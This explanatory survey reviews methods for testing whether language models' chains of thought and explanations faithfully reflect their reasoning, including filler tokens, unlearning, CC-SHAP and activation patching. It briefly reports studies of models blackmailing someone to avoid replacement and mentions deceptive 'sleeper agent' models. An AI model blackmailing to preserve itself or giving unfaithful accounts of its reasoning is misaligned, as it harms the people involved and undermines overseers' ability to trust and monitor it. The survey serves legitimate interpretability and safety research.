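Even a model that needs some reasoning can often recover a damaged fact from the question. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports on models that reason about molecules. When the researchers corrupted the chain of thought's description of a molecule's functional groups (the clusters of atoms that determine how it reacts), 1% to 11% of answers changed. When they corrupted the same kind of information in the input, 16% to 78% changed. Swapping the entire chain changed about 30% of answers that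 had been correct, so the models did use it.

The ambiguity worsened when researchers began using these tests to judge individual chains. Lanham and colleagues used filler tokens to look for a rise in accuracy across a dataset. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) instead replaces the end of a chain with filler and counts the replaced reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Zaman and Srivastava applied a similar test to chains that had omitted a hint. If a question is easy enough for the model to answer without the replaced reasoning, the chain will fail such a test even if that reasoning is honest.

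### Text that the model would not have written

A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may simply be confused by the altered input. An argument that stops halfway and is followed by a demand for the answer, or a long row of dots in place of the reasoning, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA fell slightly in the filler test as the row of dots grew. Zaman and Srivastava use a single set of three dots because they had found repeated filler to be less reliable. The filler test's original null result on hidden computation may not hold generally, since Garcia cites later work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens did serve as computation steps.

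Garcia found a different problem in a common version of the mistake test, which alters some steps in place and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. The chains were reference solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and they usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the large drop came mostly from the model copying that line. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, models with 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right, while Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. The models were reading someone else's finished solution, which is a different task from reasoning, but the result is a good reason to distrust in-place edits on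 small models.

Researchers can avoid strange text by letting the model write the alternative itself. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers keep the chain up to some point, sample many continuations, and, if they need a certain property, pick a continuation that has it. They report that artificial edits have small and unstable effects by comparison, at least in decision-making tasks. In scenarios where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, sentences expressing a wish to preserve itself had little influence on whether it went on to blackmail, so a reader who took them as the motive would probably be wrong.

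### Unlearning one step

However carefully researchers edit the text, the model still has everything it learned in training. Delete the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from a chain of thought and the model can supply the fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove it from there. Their method, called FUR, works as follows:

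1. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences, of which there are usually six to nine.
3. Starting from the original model each time, they train it to make one sentence less probable. The training uses only the sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model forgets the information and not how to write reasoning. It changes only one weight matrix in each layer, in a part of the network that earlier research identified as a store of facts. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on four sentences from other chains close to what they were.
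4. They ask the altered model the question again, with no chain of thought.

If unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful. To score a single sentence, they measure how much probability the original answer $y$ loses,

$$\text{score of sentence } i = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)}),$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)}$ is the model that has unlearned sentence $i$.

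Training a model to forget one thing can damage others, so Tutek and colleagues made three checks. *Efficacy* is the percentage by which the probability of the sentence fell. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the answer stayed the same. They also tested general ability on MMLU. They ran the checks on LLaMA-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, using about 230 questions from each of four datasets: ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) and a set about sports. Efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% and specificity from 95% to 99.5%, and MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

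Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and dataset. Among cases where the answer had changed both with and without a chain, GPT-4o mini judged that the new chain supported a different answer from the old one 67% to 94% of the time. This is better evidence than a changed answer alone, since random damage wouldn't necessarily give the model a new argument for its new answer.

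People were poor at telling which sentences mattered. Fifteen annotators rated how well individual sentences supported the predicted answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the unlearning scores (0.15).

### How much of the change is side damage?

Tutek and colleagues report that the more thoroughly they unlearned the sentences, the more answers changed, with a correlation of about 0.93. They take this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage elsewhere, which could also explain the correlation. When they raised the learning rate for LLaMA-3-8B on 30 StrategyQA questions, the share of faithful chains rose from 33% to 87%, while specificity fell from 95% to 79%.

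The figures at their final settings are more reassuring. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, unlearning a sentence changed the answer to the question it came from 14% of the time and the answers to other questions about 4% of the time. For every other combination of model and dataset, the ratio was at least four to one. So unlearning does affect something relevant to the question.

The verdict on a whole chain is less secure, because one changed answer in eight or nine attempts is enough to count the chain as faithful. If side damage changed the answer independently in 4% of attempts, it alone would make about 31% of the StrategyQA chains look faithful, close to the reported 30.65%. That calculation exaggerates the problem, since the changes evidently weren't independent. They were concentrated in certain questions, where on average about four different sentences each changed the answer. All four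 may have mattered, or the model may have been so close to undecided that any disturbance would have changed its answer. Unlearning an unrelated sentence and asking the same question would help to separate these cases, but none of the three checks does that.

Tutek and colleagues describe their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the intervention is valid. A faithful chain can still fail the test if the unlearning was too weak or the model had another way to reach the same answer. But the score could also be too high if the unlearning damaged more than the targeted step.

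The method also takes far longer than editing text. A run over one dataset averaged nearly 18 hours on one or two GPUs, while writing the mistakes for a comparison test took 20 to 40 minutes. It also needs the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### One chain, two verdicts

Tutek and colleagues give an example that shows how the two approaches can disagree. They ask LLaMA-3-8B whether Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes that he "is a skilled rapper, but that doesn't necessarily mean he's good at math." It adds that his lyrics are about storytelling and wordplay, and that rhyming about numbers isn't the same as solving hard problems.

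The mistake test changes the first sentence to say that he is a talented mathematician but not necessarily good at rapping. If the model reads the altered chain and still answers "no", its answer doesn't depend on that sentence of the text. This would be reasonable, because the other sentences still support "no".

Now suppose they unlearn the original sentence instead and ask the question without a chain, and the model answers "yes". Its earlier "no" depended on its stored knowledge that Eminem is a rapper. This doesn't contradict the first test, which showed only that the model doesn't need the written sentence when the rest of the chain remains. The second test shows that the model uses the knowledge when it answers without written reasoning.

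The TV question could show the opposite pattern. Changing 24% to 20% in the text changed the answer, but unlearning the step might not, because the model has no stored knowledge of Huhulians to unlearn and the percentages are still in the question when researchers ask it again. An unchanged answer wouldn't mean that the written calculation had no effect on the original answer. If the model can't solve the problem without writing it out, its initial answers with and without written reasoning will probably differ, and the unlearning test will leave the question out. The test therefore tends to exclude the questions where written reasoning matters most. Tutek and colleagues chose factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

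The measured rates also differ, and either test can give the higher one. With LLaMA-3-8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning a step changed the answer for 40% of chains, and adding a mistake changed it for 16%. With Phi-3 on StrategyQA, the figures were 22% and 50%. Unlearning gave the higher rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which Tutek and colleagues interpret as a sign that tests on the text underestimate faithfulness. Part of the gap may come from how they added the mistakes. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, while Tutek and colleagues replaced one sentence and kept the rest, including any later sentence that stated the original conclusion. Given Garcia's results, small models would often have followed that later sentence.

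### Reasoning models in 2026

Current reasoning models write much longer chains, and they use them. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it must avoid an expected name, such as Einstein. That name appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% afterwards, depending on the model and the reason given. This shows that text in the reasoning can control the answer, though an explicit order to leave out Einstein is much more direct than an ordinary step in an argument.

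It is harder to tell how much of the ordinary text matters. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used early answering on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. They dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes much of the ambiguity in the 2023 results. In most of the chains they examined from gpt-oss-20b, a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. The shift to a final answer came after 13% to 23% of the chain in the Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

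They then altered numbers on either side of that point in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time when the changes came before the point, and 95% when they came after. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", which seems too strong, because changing half the numbers in it still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The model also spends much of this text checking its work, and a check that finds no error won't change the answer, though it might have changed it if there had been an error.

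Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how far the probability of the final answer moves, once with the earlier steps intact ($\Delta_{\text{intact}}$) and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well ($\Delta_{\text{changed}}$). The score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right).$$

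The second measurement is meant to catch steps that matter but repeat something said earlier. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's chains mostly preserved its accuracy. Larger models generally had fewer low-scoring steps, the reverse of the trend in 2023, although the measure is different.

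The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b long before it appeared in the text, especially on questions that only required recall. They found more genuine reasoning on hard science questions. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than difficulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) didn't reproduce the early signal in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, but it used a somewhat different method and doesn't claim to contradict *Reasoning Theater*.

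In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sample 50 continuations from each point in an unedited chain and record how often the model reaches the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised that rate from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-sounding remark earlier had no effect. Nearly all chains for the hardest problems contained at least one such decisive step, and easier problems had fewer.

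They also report that turning on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. On these problems, the model usually reaches the correct answer whichever particular sentences it writes. They describe the problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the sampled continuations include new reasoning, so the model may still need to work the problems out in writing.

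## Eight faithfulness tests compared on eleven models

Atanasova, Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues had each used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether their tests would give similar results on the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests side by side in a paper released in 2023 and presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. They also argued that none of the tests measures faithfulness.

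### Is consistency necessary, and is it enough?

The tests check whether a model's outputs on specially prepared inputs are consistent with one another, without examining the process that produced them. Since the answer and the explanation may come from different processes, the outputs can be consistent even when the explanation is false. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the tests measure this *self-consistency*, which they call necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

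It clearly isn't sufficient. If someone inserts a harmless adjective into the bamboo example, a model that goes by the word "not" will keep both its answer and its good reason. Only a well-chosen edit, such as having the woman give her sticks away, would expose the model, and someone has to think of that edit. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a police interrogation that may run for hours before the suspect slips. They point out that researchers took some time to notice that natural language inference systems could answer without the premise. A pass is therefore provisional. The extreme case they mention is a "sleeper agent", a deceptive model whose outputs look consistent on the surface. They would prefer something like a lie detector, which reads signs that a suspect can't easily suppress. (Real lie detectors are not a great advertisement for this, since someone still has to interpret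 the signs.)

It is less obvious whether faithfulness requires consistency. Faithfulness is a property of one explanation of one answer, while consistency is a relation between outputs on several inputs. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" because selling means taking money, and gives that as its explanation, but answers "neutral" when someone deletes a comma from the input. The model is erratic, but its first explanation may still accurately explain its first answer. Parcalabescu and Frank seem to allow for this when they write that a model could use shared parameters while giving contradictory answers.

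Some of the tests also record a failure when the model's statements are consistent. For example, a model can ignore an error planted in its chain of thought, because the question still gives the right figure, without contradicting itself. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false.

A faithful explanation can't imply something false about how the model will answer a new input, as long as the model works out that answer in the same way as before. But the tests don't check whether the model works in the same way on the edited input. So a failed test is evidence against an explanation, but that evidence is weaker if the model is erratic.

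### The scores

Parcalabescu and Frank tested LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, each in a base version and a chat version trained to follow instructions. They also tested GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The five tasks, with 100 examples each, were e-SNLI, ComVE and three from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, on causal judgement, ambiguous pronouns and logical deduction. They ran both of Atanasova and colleagues' tests, the hint test, Lanham and colleagues' four ways of damaging a chain of thought, and an eighth measure of their own, CC-SHAP.

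Here are some of the e-SNLI results, as the percentage of examples that each test counted as faithful:

| Test | Counts as faithful if the answer | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b-chat | Falcon-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | stays, or the explanation mentions the word | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Planted hint | stays, or the reasoning mentions the hint | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | changes | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
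| Filler tokens | changes | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | changes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | stays | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

The scores for LLaMA 2-7b run from 1% to 65%, and for Falcon-7b from 0% to 99%.

GPT-2 scored exactly 0% or 100% on some tests because its answer never changed when its chain of thought was altered or a hint was added. An unchanged answer counts as faithful under paraphrasing and hints, but as unfaithful under the other three changes to the chain of thought, so these scores reflect the scoring rules more than they reflect GPT-2. Edits to the question could change its answer, however. Asked whether "Lobsters live in the ocean" or "Lobsters live in the mountains" goes against common sense, it picked the ocean, explaining that the sentence is a common phrase in English. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Fat lobsters live in the mountains",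 it picked the mountains and didn't mention "fat", so it failed the insertion test. They then replaced the ocean sentence with GPT-2's original explanation. It again picked the mountains, which counts as a pass on the test that rebuilds the input from the explanation.

The scoring rules affect the larger models too. Paraphrasing and adding mistakes both have a second model rewrite part of the chain, but the paraphrasing test requires the answer to stay the same and the mistakes test requires it to change. A model that kept its answer after a harmless rewording and changed it after an error would do well on both. But across the eleven models, the published scores on the two tests have a correlation of about −0.89 on e-SNLI, −0.8 on ComVE and −0.7 on the pronoun task. The three tests that reward a changed answer correlate with one another at roughly 0.9 on e-SNLI. Parcalabescu and Frank don't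 calculate these figures, which follow from their tables, and eleven related models are a small sample. Still, all four tests seem to measure mostly how easily a model's answer changes, with the paraphrasing test scoring it in the opposite direction from the other three.

Their overall ranking is also hard to use, because it averages all the tests, and averaging a test with its near mirror image cancels out much of what either one measured. They find LLaMA 2-7b and LLaMA 2-13b-chat the most self-consistent and Falcon-7b the least, but advise caution.

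Many of the models couldn't do the tasks. LLaMA 2-7b got 23% of the e-SNLI examples right when answering directly, while guessing would give 33%. On ComVE, where guessing gives 50%, LLaMA 2-13b-chat and Mistral-7b-chat both got 94% when answering directly, but 48% and 62% when they wrote a chain of thought first. An explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the faithfulness scores. But asking for reasoning evidently changed how these models answered, so the tests on post-hoc explanations and the tests on chains of thought measured rather different behaviour.

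### Chat models and larger models

Parcalabescu and Frank report that chat models are more self-consistent than base models. The evidence comes mainly from CC-SHAP. For post-hoc explanations, the chat version had the higher CC-SHAP score in all 15 comparisons for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and in 7 of 10 for Falcon. For chains of thought, it scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and in 4 of 10 for Falcon. The evidence from the other tests is much less clear. In the table above, LLaMA 2-7b-chat scores below its base version on four of the six tests.

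The study reports that it could neither detect nor exclude a trend with model size. It had little chance of detecting one, because no family had more than two sizes, and with 100 examples a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Most tests also gave noticeably different results when repeated, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

Larger studies have since found a trend with model size, including Siegel and colleagues' (2025) study of insertion tests on 75 models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. The correlation between model size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. The 2023 study probably found no trend because its sample was small.

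It is less certain that the trend reflects self-knowledge. A model that is good at a task can identify edits that change the correct answer, and if it usually answers correctly, its own answer will change too. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as reasons, which would happen if those models were just better at the task.

### What the disagreement proves

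Parcalabescu and Frank treat the spread of scores as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. The tests also rank the models differently. On e-SNLI, Falcon-7b comes near the bottom of the eleven models for early answering and near the top for paraphrasing. Different scores alone wouldn't show that the tests fail to measure faithfulness, because they could be measuring the same thing on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do.

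So the tests can't all be measuring one quantity, and there was no strong reason to think they were. The insertion test examines a post-hoc explanation and the hint test examines a chain of thought, so the 65% and the 1% for LLaMA 2-7b come from different pieces of text. In Siegel and colleagues' (2024) terms, the hint test measures explanatory faithfulness and early answering measures causal faithfulness, so a model could score high on one and low on the other without contradiction.

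When tests that claim to measure the same thing disagree, as these do, at most one can be right, but one still might be. Even agreement would be weak evidence of validity, since early answering and filler tokens agree largely because the same event raises the score on both. Identifying a valid test requires cases where the correct verdict is known independently, and this comparison had none.

Sun and colleagues extended the comparison by training models to do better on one chain-of-thought metric and checking whether the others improve too. They say they are measuring how far the metrics agree, not whether any of them is valid. In her thesis, Sun concludes that current metrics implement different notions of faithfulness, which fits the 2023 results better than the idea that they are all failed attempts to measure the same notion.

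### Comparing what the model used

CC-SHAP compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation.

The contributions are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input tokens and the payout is the probability of the output token. Let $v(S)$ be that probability when the model sees only the tokens in the set $S$, with the rest hidden. For an input of $N$ tokens, the Shapley value of token $j$ is

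$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the difference that token $j$ makes when added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is a weight, chosen so that $\phi_j$ is the average difference over every order in which someone could reveal the tokens one by one. (The paper prints the weight without a factor of $1/N$, which makes no difference to CC-SHAP because the factor cancels in the next step.)

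In an invented example with two tokens, "not" and "selling", the probability of "contradiction" is 0.3 with both hidden, 0.7 with only "not" visible, 0.4 with only "selling" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. "Not" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Selling" adds 0.1 if first and 0.2 if second, so its value is 0.15. Shapley values always add up to the full change in probability, which here is the rise of 0.6 from 0.3 to 0.9.

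An exact calculation requires every subset of the tokens. Thirty tokens have over a billion subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p+1$ subsets for $p$ tokens, or 61 for 30 tokens. The values are therefore fairly rough estimates.

Next they turn each value into a share of the total, keeping its sign:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

This puts the answer and the explanation on the same scale. An explanation has many tokens, and each has its own set of shares over the input, so they average them. For an explanation of $T$ tokens,

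$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^{\,t},$$

where $r_j^{\,t}$ is the share of input token $j$ in producing the explanation's token $t$. Finally, they compare the shares for the answer, $a$, with the averaged shares for the explanation, $c$, by cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two patterns are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

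For example, let an input have three tokens with shares of $(0.6, 0.3, -0.1)$ for the answer. Let the explanation have two tokens, with shares of $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$, which average to $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. Then

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{0.6 \cdot 0.2 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 - 0.1 \cdot 0.1}{\sqrt{0.46}\,\sqrt{0.54}} = \frac{0.32}{0.498} \approx 0.64.$$

The answer depended mostly on the first token and the explanation mostly on the second, but the score is still fairly high because both tokens contributed positively to the answer and the explanation.

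By that standard the real scores were very low. For post-hoc explanations they ranged from −0.27 to 0.26 across all models and tasks, so the inputs that mattered for the answer had little to do with the inputs that mattered for the explanation. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the insertion test, but only weakly. Of 55 correlations between the two, one for each model and task, only nine reached 0.2, which is roughly the level at which a correlation over 100 examples can be distinguished from chance.

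### Does CC-SHAP get closer to the model?

CC-SHAP gives a graded score for each example, works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, needs no judge to decide whether an explanation "mentions" something, and shows which tokens contributed differently to the answer and the explanation. However, it takes about 4 minutes per example. Generating and testing a paraphrase takes about 3 minutes, and a hint test needs only two runs of the model.

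Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP needs no input edits and gets nearer to the model's inner workings than tests that only compare outputs. Nobody has to write an edit by hand, but the method hides tokens many times for each example, and hiding a token is an edit. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025), which applies CC-SHAP to suspicious emails, describes replacing tokens with a padding token and recording the shift in probability. People don't write sentences full of padding, so the worry about out-of-distribution inputs applies here too. The method also calculates everything from output probabilities. Having them doesn't necessarily bring a researcher much closer to the model's inner workings, since the Phi-CCT of Siegel and colleagues loses little without them.

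They also propose that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute to it much as they contributed to the answer. This is doubtful, because a model that writes "bamboo sticks" in its explanation relies heavily on those words in the input, whether or not they influenced its answer. An honest explanation such as "I went by the word 'not' and ignored the bamboo sticks" would therefore depend on input that did not affect the answer. The averaging can also hide a token's influence. If an input token raises the probability of half the words in an explanation and lowers it for the other half, its shares may cancel to zero.

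High scores can be equally uninformative. GPT-2 has the highest chain-of-thought score in the comparison, 0.35 on ComVE. It scored 0.425 on the lobster question, where its reasoning was a numbered list that kept repeating "What is the problem?" and "What is the solution?"

CC-SHAP was much more stable than the other measures when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their runs. They attribute this to the input contributions, which stay almost the same even when the model writes a different explanation. They count the stability in CC-SHAP's favour, but a measure of explanations ought to depend on what the explanation says.

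In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues found the same insensitivity on a much larger scale. They collected 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two LLaMA 3 models. Computing Shapley values at 4 minutes an answer would have taken most of a year on one machine, so they used two faster kinds of attribution. LIME hides tokens at random and fits a simple model to the results, while layer integrated gradients (LIG) uses the slope of the output with respect to the model's internal representation of the input. They sampled five explanations for each question. On one dataset, using LIME, the average cosine similarity barely differed between the worst of the five (0.077) and the best (0.087).

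Admoni and colleagues recommend Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens by contribution. It gives 0.5 in the toy case above. On the same dataset, scores ranged from 0.05 for the worst explanation to 0.32 for the best. This separates explanations better, but a wider spread doesn't prove that the measure is better, because the best of five noisy scores will always beat the worst by some margin. They also give an example in which the model answered "windy". An explanation about wind filling sails scored 0.25, and one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08. The first is obviously more plausible, but that doesn't show it is more faithful.

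The scores depend heavily on the attribution method. For the larger LLaMA model on that dataset, average cosine similarity was higher with LIME than with LIG (0.08 against 0.02), while average Spearman correlation was higher with LIG (0.42 against 0.18). Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring explanations. The gains carried over to other datasets but not from one attribution method to the other. If the training had made the explanations more faithful in general, scores should have risen under both methods. It is a separate question whether SHAP credits the right tokens.

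Parcalabescu and Frank write that CC-SHAP, like the tests they criticize, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness. They consider it a step in the right direction and leave the study of models' inner workings to future research.

### Three assumptions behind changing the input

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues objected to tests that alter the input on different grounds. Such tests, they argue, rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in 2020, and all three fail for large language models:

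- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The *prediction assumption* is that similar decisions on similar inputs mean similar reasoning, and vice versa.
- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest.

Jacovi and Goldberg were describing what other researchers took for granted. They didn't endorse the linearity assumption, and they thought the prediction assumption was better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

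Herrewijnen and colleagues cite nondeterminism as an objection to the model assumption. A model's output can vary between runs on the same prompt, and much of this variation comes from sampling. If a model gives "neutral" a probability of 60% and "entailment" 40%, two runs can give different answers after identical computations. Researchers can avoid this by comparing probabilities, or by always taking the most probable token, as Siegel and colleagues do. Some variation remains in commercial systems even at settings that are supposed to be deterministic. A more basic problem with the model assumption is that a model using the premise and a model using only the word "not" can agree on thousands of examples.

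They object to the prediction assumption because models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Changing the spacing or capitalization, adding "Please answer this question", or asking for an explanation can alter an answer. They suggest measuring this sensitivity separately. If irrelevant edits change 10% of a model's answers and a planted error changes 12%, the result is very little evidence that the error itself affected the answers.

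The paper challenges the linearity assumption by arguing that a model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge, so that removing the important words changes nothing. It adds that an unchanged answer can itself be evidence, because if the explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation was probably wrong about what the answer depended on. That seems right, so stored knowledge complicates these tests but doesn't make them useless.

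Independence fails when words interact or can substitute for each other, so stored knowledge isn't really an example of that failure. Suppose either of two words would be enough to produce an answer. Deleting only one leaves the answer unchanged, and Shapley values give each word half the credit. Neither result shows that each word was sufficient on its own.

These methods also don't all need all three assumptions. An insertion test compares the same model's answers with and without an added word. If the answer changes and the change isn't noise, the word made a difference, even if its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

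### Do the objections reach internal measures?

Herrewijnen and colleagues don't ask whether their objections also apply to measures that change a model's activations or weights. Some of them do.

Nondeterminism mostly doesn't affect internal causal measures, because a researcher who intervenes on an activation can record the probability of the answer directly, without sampling a token. But the researcher still has to choose an explanation to test, and if the model writes a different one on each run, a result for one is little evidence about the others. This problem limits every method equally.

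If removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer, a small change to an activation or a weight might do so too, for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The changed activation may also be one that no real text would produce, much like a sentence full of padding. Like input tests, internal measures therefore need a control that makes an irrelevant change of similar size. Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method lacked this control.

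The problem of backup reasons still applies in full. If either of two routes through the model is enough to produce an answer, disabling one leaves the answer unchanged, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the disabled route played no part.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry that asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. This depends more on when the explanation is requested than on the type of measure. A request made after the answer can't affect it, but a request to reason first can, and the drop from 94% to 48% on ComVE suggests how much. Applying an internal measure to that chain of thought would still test the altered decision.

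Internal measures have a clear advantage for stored knowledge, because they can target a fact in the weights, or in the activations after the model has recalled it.

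## Activation patching of answers and explanations

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compare what caused the answer with what caused the explanation, as CC-SHAP does, but they look for the causes among the model's activations. They call their measure *Causal Faithfulness* (CaF). They first released the paper in 2024, and the main results are the same in the 2025 conference version.

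### Restoring one activation at a time

CaF relies on *activation patching*, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and record how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the three runs this requires. In the *clean run*, the model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researchers save its activations. In the *corrupted run*, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In the *patched run*, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researchers replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation probably carries information that matters for the answer.

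The same procedure works on the bamboo example. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9, and changing "selling" to "donating" in the premise lowers it to 0.1. The total effect of the edit is 0.8. The researchers then run the model on the edited text but restore the original activation for that word at layer 10, and the probability rises to 0.7. The *indirect effect* of that activation is 0.6. In general, for the token at position $i$ and for layer $l$,

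$$\text{indirect effect}(i,l) = p_{\text{patched}(i,l)}(y) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(y),$$

where $y$ is the answer the model gave in the clean run.

Yeo and colleagues repeat this for every layer and for every token from the first edited word onward. They skip the earlier tokens because, in the models they use, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. The activations before the edit are therefore the same in both runs, and patching them would change nothing. The results form a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

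They then make a second matrix for the post-hoc explanation by measuring how much each restored activation changes the probability of each token in the explanation and averaging over those tokens.

For e-SNLI and CoS-E, Yeo and colleagues took the words that human annotators had marked as justifying the correct answer and changed them by hand so that a different answer became correct. They left out the "neutral" items in e-SNLI, which have no marked words. For ComVE, they gave the model only the nonsensical sentence and asked it to confirm that the sentence was nonsensical, then replaced that sentence with the sensible one.

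### From two matrices to one score

CaF is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, calculated as in CC-SHAP but over every combination of token and layer. Yeo and colleagues also calculate a token-level version, CaF(T), which first combines the layers for each token, and a layer-level version, CaF(L), which first combines the tokens for each layer. These can give very different results. Here is an invented case with two tokens as rows and two layers as columns:

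$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The token totals are $(0.8, 0.2)$ for both the answer and the explanation, so CaF(T) is 1. The layer totals are $(0.8, 0.2)$ for the answer and $(0.2, 0.8)$ for the explanation, so CaF(L) is $0.32/0.68 \approx 0.47$. No position is nonzero in both full matrices, so CaF is 0.

In this case the explanation depended on the same words as the answer, to the same degree, but at different layers. Yeo and colleagues want CaF to penalize this because they think a faithfulness test should consider how a model processes each word as well as which words it uses. But an explanation can be faithful without repeating the process it describes. A model could work out at an early layer that selling means taking money, use that result for its answer, and use the same result from a later layer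 when it writes the explanation. If the answer and explanation prompts begin with the same text, the model computes the same activations for that text both times, so the two matrices can differ in those rows only because later tokens use those activations differently.

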